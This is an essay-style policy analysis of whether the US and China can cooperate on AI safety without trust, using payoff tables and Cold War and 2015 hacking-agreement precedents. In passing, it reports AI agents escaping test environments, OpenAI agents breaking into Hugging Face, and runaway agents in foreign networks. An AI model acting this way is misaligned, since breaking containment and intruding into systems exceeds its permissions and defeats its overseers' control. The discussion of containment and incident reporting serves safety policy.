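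In *U.S., China headed for AI collision*, the computer scientist Etzioni cites two US prosecutions as evidence of bad faith. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export about 400 advanced chips to China illegally. The four allegedly lied about the chips' destination and received $3.89 million from China. In 2020 prosecutors indicted the telecoms company Huawei, alleging that it paid bonuses to employees who obtained rivals' secrets.

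The smuggling charges are against individuals and a company, and breaking American export law is different from breaking a promise Beijing has made. But a treaty would probably depend on tracking chips, because they are almost the only part of AI that inspectors could count, and these defendants allegedly got 400 of them past the authorities with a false address.

Beijing could also gain from talks that don't make anyone safer. Singer (2026) says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong (2026) shares the common American suspicion that Beijing wants to write the rules for AI to its own advantage.

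If American companies paused during diplomatic talks, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to Qi's Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). The Chinese experts Qi consulted thought American calls for a slowdown were an attempt to contain China.

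The last objection is about status. *China is not our peer* (Harsanyi, 2026) calls it "wishful or misguided thinking" to see China as America's equal, at least while the United States keeps a free and open economy. Anyone who shares that view can object that joint rules would give Beijing an equal say over a technology in which it is behind, and that Wang Yi would give up nothing to get the "first-tier" rank he claimed in Xiong'an.

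This objection is stronger against a joint authority over AI, which would treat China as an equal, than against a phone call to warn Beijing about a gang of hackers, which wouldn't. Hackers could also shut down a hospital with a model that isn't the world's best.

Sceptics could also point out that Washington can act alone. By July 2026 the Trump administration had pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. The administration was also considering restrictions on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models.

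But these measures control only American companies. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that Washington would struggle to organise a worldwide boycott of Chinese models, because other countries have seen that it can switch off American ones overnight. As long as Chinese models stay available, a criminal in a third country can use them whatever Washington does. The sceptics are right to doubt promises, but they have no obvious way to deal with Chinese models.

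### Proposals that don't depend on trust

Several writers accept most of the sceptics' premises and still want the two governments to cooperate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. In this approach the important decisions are domestic, but the governments can use talks to share warnings and methods and to see what the other is doing, so that neither assumes the worst.

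Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. A way to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment would probably qualify. A detailed test of a model's ability to design viruses might not, because it could show how to build a model that designs them. Officials would have to guess at both percentages, though, and the people best able to estimate them work for the AI companies.

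Sheehan thinks the talks should give each side confidence that the other understands the risks, which is different from confidence in its intentions. An American expert who asks how a Chinese lab tests for a particular danger can usually tell from the answer whether anyone there has thought hard about it. This seems right, but as Sheehan admits, people who understand a risk may still decide to take it.

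In May, Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, wanted the two sides to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", groups who try to make a model misbehave before its release. In September, Singer (2026) proposed a series of small agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing verification tools in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*. He noted that neither country can yet test with confidence whether a model is safe.

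Singer also says each side should keep some information to itself. The Americans could explain the broad criteria used to decide who got access to Mythos, but not the techniques that defeat its safeguards. Both sides could discuss how to keep AI agents inside their test environments, using what is already public about the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. They shouldn't exchange the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models.

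Thorbecke, the Bloomberg columnist, relies more on openness. She quotes Sheehan with approval, but also wants companies to disclose more of their accidents. She cites Hugging Face's chief executive, who has wondered what would have happened if his company had kept quiet about the break-in. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial meetings since 2023, and she wants many more. She also thinks investors in both countries should demand better safety practices. Investors might influence companies that need to raise money, but they would have no effect on an army or a spy agency.

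Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down AI development, but that they still have plenty to talk about. Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, also wants to compete and cooperate at the same time. Neither position would require an American company to give up its lead. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, goes further. It didn't expect a treaty from the September talks either, but it wanted the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

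Singer, Sheehan and Thorbecke all reject trading chips for safety, which Sebastian Mallaby would consider. Sheehan argues that safety takes sustained effort, which nobody makes as a grudging concession. That is convincing for research and testing, but less convincing for a promise not to publish the files of a dangerous model, because a company can keep that promise without enthusiasm and everyone would notice if it didn't. Rejecting the trade also rules out offering one of the few things Beijing wants badly enough to accept such a limit. The chips may still be too much to concede, since they would help China train better models of every kind.

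Some of the more ambitious proposals don't rely on trust either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used to train any one model. Because the parties distrust each other, the coalition would track AI chips to verify the cap. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who took his warning about loss of control to Shanghai, told Congress in June 2025 that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Beall (2025) wanted to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but was open to narrow talks and perhaps to a deal if it could be verified.

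Friedman is much more confident than any of them that the two countries will cooperate. He wrote in September 2025 that "they will have no choice." But the same column predicts that without cooperation they will drift slowly into walled-off national AI systems, with more mistrust and less innovation. So they do have a choice, and they may already be choosing not to cooperate. Even if Friedman meant that they have no other sensible choice, two governments can each do what seems sensible to them and still end up with a result that both dislike.

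### When cooperation pays

A small table with invented numbers shows how. The first figure in each pair is the American result. In the warnings column, each government decides whether to tell the other about criminals who are using AI. A government that sends a warning loses 1 point because it reveals a little of what its spies can see. It also gains 3 points, because the other government can stop the criminals before they start a crisis or pick a new target. The government that receives the warning gains 3 points too.

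In the column on restraint, each government decides whether to hold back its most powerful model. If both do, each gains 3 points in safety. If only one does, the other takes the lead and gains 5, while the one that held back loses 2.

| Who cooperates | Sharing warnings | Holding back a model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States | 2, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Only China | 3, 2 | 5, −2 |
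| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each country does better by sharing warnings, whatever the other does, so no promise is needed. If China shares, the United States gets 5 points by sharing too and 3 by keeping quiet. If China keeps quiet, the United States gets 2 points by sharing and 0 by keeping quiet. Restraint, however, is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 points when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

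Repetition can help. Over three years, two governments that both held back would get 9 points each. If one cheated, and the other caught it after a year and stopped cooperating, the cheating government would get only 5. But if the cheating stayed hidden for two years, that government would get 10. So restraint depends on how fast each side can detect a breach, which is why the sceptics' point about verification is so important. Restraint also depends on there being a next round. An official who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate for good has no reason to care about the third year.

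However, the payoff for cheating may be smaller than 5. Writing in Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong question whether AI is a race that one country wins at the other's expense. If going ahead alone were worth only 2 points, because the leader might lose control of its own model, each government would hold back as long as it expected the other to. A government could still cheat out of fear that the other would, but it would have no reason to cheat for gain. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Beall's remark about a race that nobody can win implies something similar.

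LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that if the two countries are now nearly tied, they should race less. A country with no lead does give up less by slowing down, but a near tie also makes a few months of secret work more valuable.

Real measures are messier than the table, and some belong partly in both columns.

| Measure | Does it pay a government that acts alone? | Could the other side detect cheating? |
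|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack by criminals or terrorists | Yes | Rarely, but there is little to gain from silence |
| Reporting one's own runaway AI agent | Usually | Often, because the victim sees the break-in |
| Testing one's own models before release | Yes, if it is quick | Partly, from published results |
| Sharing general testing methods | Yes, if they don't help to build better models | Partly, by trying them out |
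| Keeping the most dangerous models' files private | No, for a country whose companies compete by giving models away | Yes, almost at once |
| Pausing after a leap in hacking ability, so that others can repair their software | No, for the country in the lead | Only if the model is publicly released |
| Halting the training of stronger models | No | Only by tracking chips closely |

Acting on a warning also takes less trust than it seems to, because the receiver can check it. If Washington told Beijing that a gang was inside a Chinese hospital's network and named the malicious file, the hospital's engineers could look for it. Trust is a harder problem when a government blames criminals for an attack by its own hackers, as Washington thinks China did with Volt Typhoon. China could make such claims through an incident channel too, and the Americans would have to judge them on the evidence.

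A government would be less comfortable reporting its own accidents. If an American military AI agent got loose in a Chinese network, a prompt warning from the Pentagon might prevent a crisis, but it would also reveal what the agent could do and where it had been.

The repair pause comes from China Books Review and would apply whenever a new model passes a defined level of ability above the current best. Under the proposal, Beijing would accept the same duty in case a Chinese model ever overtook America's. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, without any agreement. A company may do that to protect its customers and reputation, but an intelligence agency with a new hacking tool is much less likely to wait until its targets have been repaired.

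Friedman's prediction is therefore about right for measures that benefit each side even if the other doesn't adopt them, although "self-interest" describes the motive better than "no choice". But his May 2026 plan also includes limits on release, which each government would be tempted to break. The trust adjudicator would create the same temptation, because a government could exempt its own hackers.

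### Nixon and Mao

In May 2026 Friedman compared Trump's trip to Beijing with Richard Nixon's in February 1972, which in his words "forged a tacit alliance" against the Soviet Union. Nixon's trip is a good example of cooperation without trust. The two countries had fought each other in Korea, had no diplomatic relations and disagreed about Taiwan. In the closing communiqué, each stated its own position on the island. During the same week, Henry Kissinger gave the Chinese secret intelligence about Soviet forces near their border, where Chinese and Soviet troops had fought in 1969. Washington gave up little by sharing it, and benefited if China was better prepared to resist Moscow.

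A warning about terrorists who use AI would work in much the same way. But in 1972 both sides knew exactly who the enemy was and roughly where its divisions were. A gang with an AI model may be unknown until it attacks, and the attack may first make the two governments suspect each other. American and Chinese companies also make the tools this common enemy would use, and both governments' agencies want the same tools, whereas neither country was arming the Soviet Union in 1972. And China was then far too poor to compete with America for technological leadership, so helping it didn't feel like helping a rival.

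### Arms control with the Soviet Union

Mundie takes US-Soviet arms control as the model for his three working groups. That arms control relied heavily on each side being able to see what the other was doing. The agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers and missile defences, which satellites could photograph, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences didn't allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspectors on the ground, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it.

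The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992.

Limits on AI, like limits on germ weapons, are harder to verify than limits on missiles. In both fields, the work goes on in ordinary-looking buildings, much of it has peaceful uses, and a single model or small sample can be reproduced without limit. A bare promise not to develop AI for attacking power grids would probably work no better than the germ weapons treaty. Chips are easier to monitor, because a leading model takes a great many of them and few factories can make them. A limit on very large training runs might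 therefore be verifiable, roughly as missile limits were, but it would not cover what someone did with a finished model.

Friedman points out that ownership is another difference. A Soviet leader who signed a treaty could order his rocket forces to obey it. Trump and Xi would have to make private companies obey, and then find a way to deal with the people who had already downloaded the models.

Washington and Moscow did better with measures that required neither side to give up an advantage. In the early 1960s, Americans deliberately let their Soviet counterparts know about the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Such locks would make Soviet weapons safer but no more powerful, so they pass Sheehan's test easily. In a 1971 agreement, the two countries promised to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that might risk a detonation or be mistaken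 for an attack. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September derives from that idea.

In August 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union even worked together against a third country. A Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. American satellites confirmed it, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test never took place. Neither superpower had to take the other's word or give up a weapon. The case makes Friedman's argument look a little stronger than it is, because a test site in a desert is easy to photograph and South Africa had a government that others could pressure.

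### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent is an agreement on hacking between the same two governments. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so it did not forbid operations like the theft of personnel records on about 22 million people, which the US government had disclosed earlier that year. Officials privately blamed China for that theft.

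Xi had reasons unrelated to trust for agreeing. In May 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, and shortly before the 2015 summit US officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions. The United States gave up very little, since it said it didn't steal secrets for its companies anyway.

At first the agreement seemed to work. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Some of it may have been caused by the indictments, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. Some groups had probably also become better at hiding, so the true fall was probably smaller than FireEye measured.

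By late 2018, American officials said China had broken its promise. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he added that attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made. A month later, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. Beijing denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose from an American complaint.

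On this evidence, China partly kept the agreement for perhaps two years, and the threat of sanctions probably reduced thefts as much as the promise did. Two years of fewer thefts were worth having, though a sceptic can fairly call the result a failure. Even a shorter respite would be useful in AI.

The 2015 agreement was also easier to police than most limits on AI would be. The owner of stolen secrets may notice the theft and hire a firm such as FireEye to investigate, whereas a secretly trained model harms no one until someone uses it. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would be easier to police than either the 2015 agreement or a limit on training. But it would require more of Beijing than the agreement did, and Washington already uses many of the sanctions it would need to threaten.
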